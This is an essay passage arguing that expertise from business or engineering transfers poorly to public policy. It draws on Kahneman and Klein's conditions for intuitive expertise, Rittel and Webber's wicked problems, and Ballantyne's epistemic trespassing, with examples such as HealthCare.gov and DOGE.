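Few of these studies measure skill directly, so they can't explain why some people succeed outside their field and others fail. Psychologists, planners and philosophers have proposed reasons to expect failure. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

1. People develop good judgement only where events follow regular patterns and mistakes show up quickly.
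2. Public problems often lack both, and citizens disagree about what would count as a solution.
3. People change their behaviour in response to whoever is trying to steer them, so a method that worked once may stop working.
4. A successful engineer who enters politics is therefore judging questions without the necessary competence, and past success makes this hard to notice.

### Practice and feedback

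The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in expert judgement, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein admired the intuition of people such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to learn and the person has had long practice with clear, prompt feedback. Fire commanders and experienced nurses often meet these conditions, but people who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts do not, however confident they feel.

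Programmers usually find out within seconds if a program is faulty, but school reformers can wait years to learn whether a change helped. Gates stopped funding small high schools years before researchers found that the ones in New York had worked.

Besides writing software, founders hire people, judge markets and sell products to millions of customers, and running a large public body requires some of the same work. Martinez cites two studies in which good managers improved public services. In Italian government offices, productivity rose when a better manager took over, largely because older workers retired. In public hospitals, death rates fell after people with management qualifications took charge. In both studies, each manager ran a single organisation with a well-defined service, a job closer to Nilekani's at UIDAI than to a senator's.

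Founders' own careers also raise a difficulty for the reply, because a person may start only one or two companies in a lifetime, and each takes years to succeed or fail. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, founders have had little chance to learn how to make their largest decisions, even in business. Some of what looks like good judgement may be luck, which doesn't carry over to another field.

The same doubt applies to career politicians, who should be no better at public policy than newcomers if it gives nobody useful feedback. But some parts of politics do give feedback. Elections come every few years, legislators learn the result of a vote the same day, and grant applicants get an answer within months. The Brazilian business owners were less successful at getting grants, where experience should help most.

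### Problems without an agreed goal

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, gave the best-known account of why public problems are hard to solve with engineering methods. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), they distinguished "tame" problems from "wicked" ones. A chess problem or an equation is tame because everyone agrees on the question and can tell when it has been solved. Poverty is wicked because people variously blame low wages, poor schools or a lack of jobs, and each explanation implies its own remedy. There is also no point at which poverty is finally solved, and a remedy that pleases one group may harm another.

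Rittel and Webber added that planners can't experiment freely. If a city builds a motorway to see how it works, it has to demolish the houses in its path first. They thought planners are responsible for how their mistakes affect people, whereas a scientist isn't blamed for proposing a theory that turns out to be false.

Parts of many public problems are tame, though. Checking whether a person has already enrolled in India's identity database is an engineering problem, even though Indians argue bitterly about what the database is for. The American government's health insurance website, HealthCare.gov, barely worked when it opened in October 2013. A small team that included engineers from technology companies helped get it working within about two months, and the US Digital Service, which DOGE later took over, grew out of that work. The engineers did not have to decide whether the health law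 was a good idea, because Congress had already passed it.

Trials can also make part of a wicked problem easier to handle. Altman's trial provided an estimate of how much cash payments reduce work, but people who accept that estimate still disagree about whether the extra leisure is a waste or a benefit.

### People who react

People, unlike bridges, change their behavior in response to what is designed for them. When a government sets a target, those who have to meet it look for the easiest way to satisfy the measurement. Agencies offered DOGE contracts for cancellation that they no longer needed, and school observers seem to have given teachers more generous ratings once jobs depended on them.

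People also respond to the person behind a policy. Many Democrats stopped buying Teslas because of Musk's politics. Public statements by business leaders don't seem to influence officials much. *Policymaker Responses to CEO Activism* found them a poor way to sway local politicians on police reform, and pointed to drawbacks for companies whose chief executives take political positions.

Technology executives are more used to such reactions than the comparison with bridges implies. Search engines have fought for decades with people who disguise worthless pages as useful ones, and every online marketplace deals with fraud. A founder who has run such a business may foresee cheating that a career official would miss. That experience helps less against an opponent who gains by making the race about the founder, as Democrats did in Wisconsin. Losing half the voters also puts a candidate in serious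 trouble, whereas a company can prosper without some of its customers.

### Trespassing and the outsider's advantage

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) gave the name *epistemic trespassing* to the mistake of passing judgement on questions in another field without the competence to answer them. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes who promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Trespassers are experts in their own fields, which makes their confidence understandable and leads other people to believe them.

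Under this definition, someone who changes field and acquires the necessary competence is no longer trespassing. Ballantyne also points out that many important questions belong to several fields. Deciding which hospital contracts to cancel requires someone who can search a database and someone who knows what a hospital needs, and a single expert is unlikely to be both. He recommends more modesty about such questions and more collaboration across fields. Altman worked that way when he hired social scientists to run his trial, and so did Nilekani when he had engineers work alongside civil servants.

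Outsiders sometimes solve problems that specialists have not. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010) studied 166 scientific problems that companies had failed to solve in their own laboratories and then opened to more than 12,000 outside scientists. People were more likely to produce the winning solution when the problem was further from their own field. They brought methods the specialists had not thought of trying.

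That is good evidence against leaving every problem to its usual experts. But the companies could test each proposal before adopting it, so a bad idea from an outsider did them little harm. An outsider who runs a government department may be able to carry out an idea before anyone has tested it.
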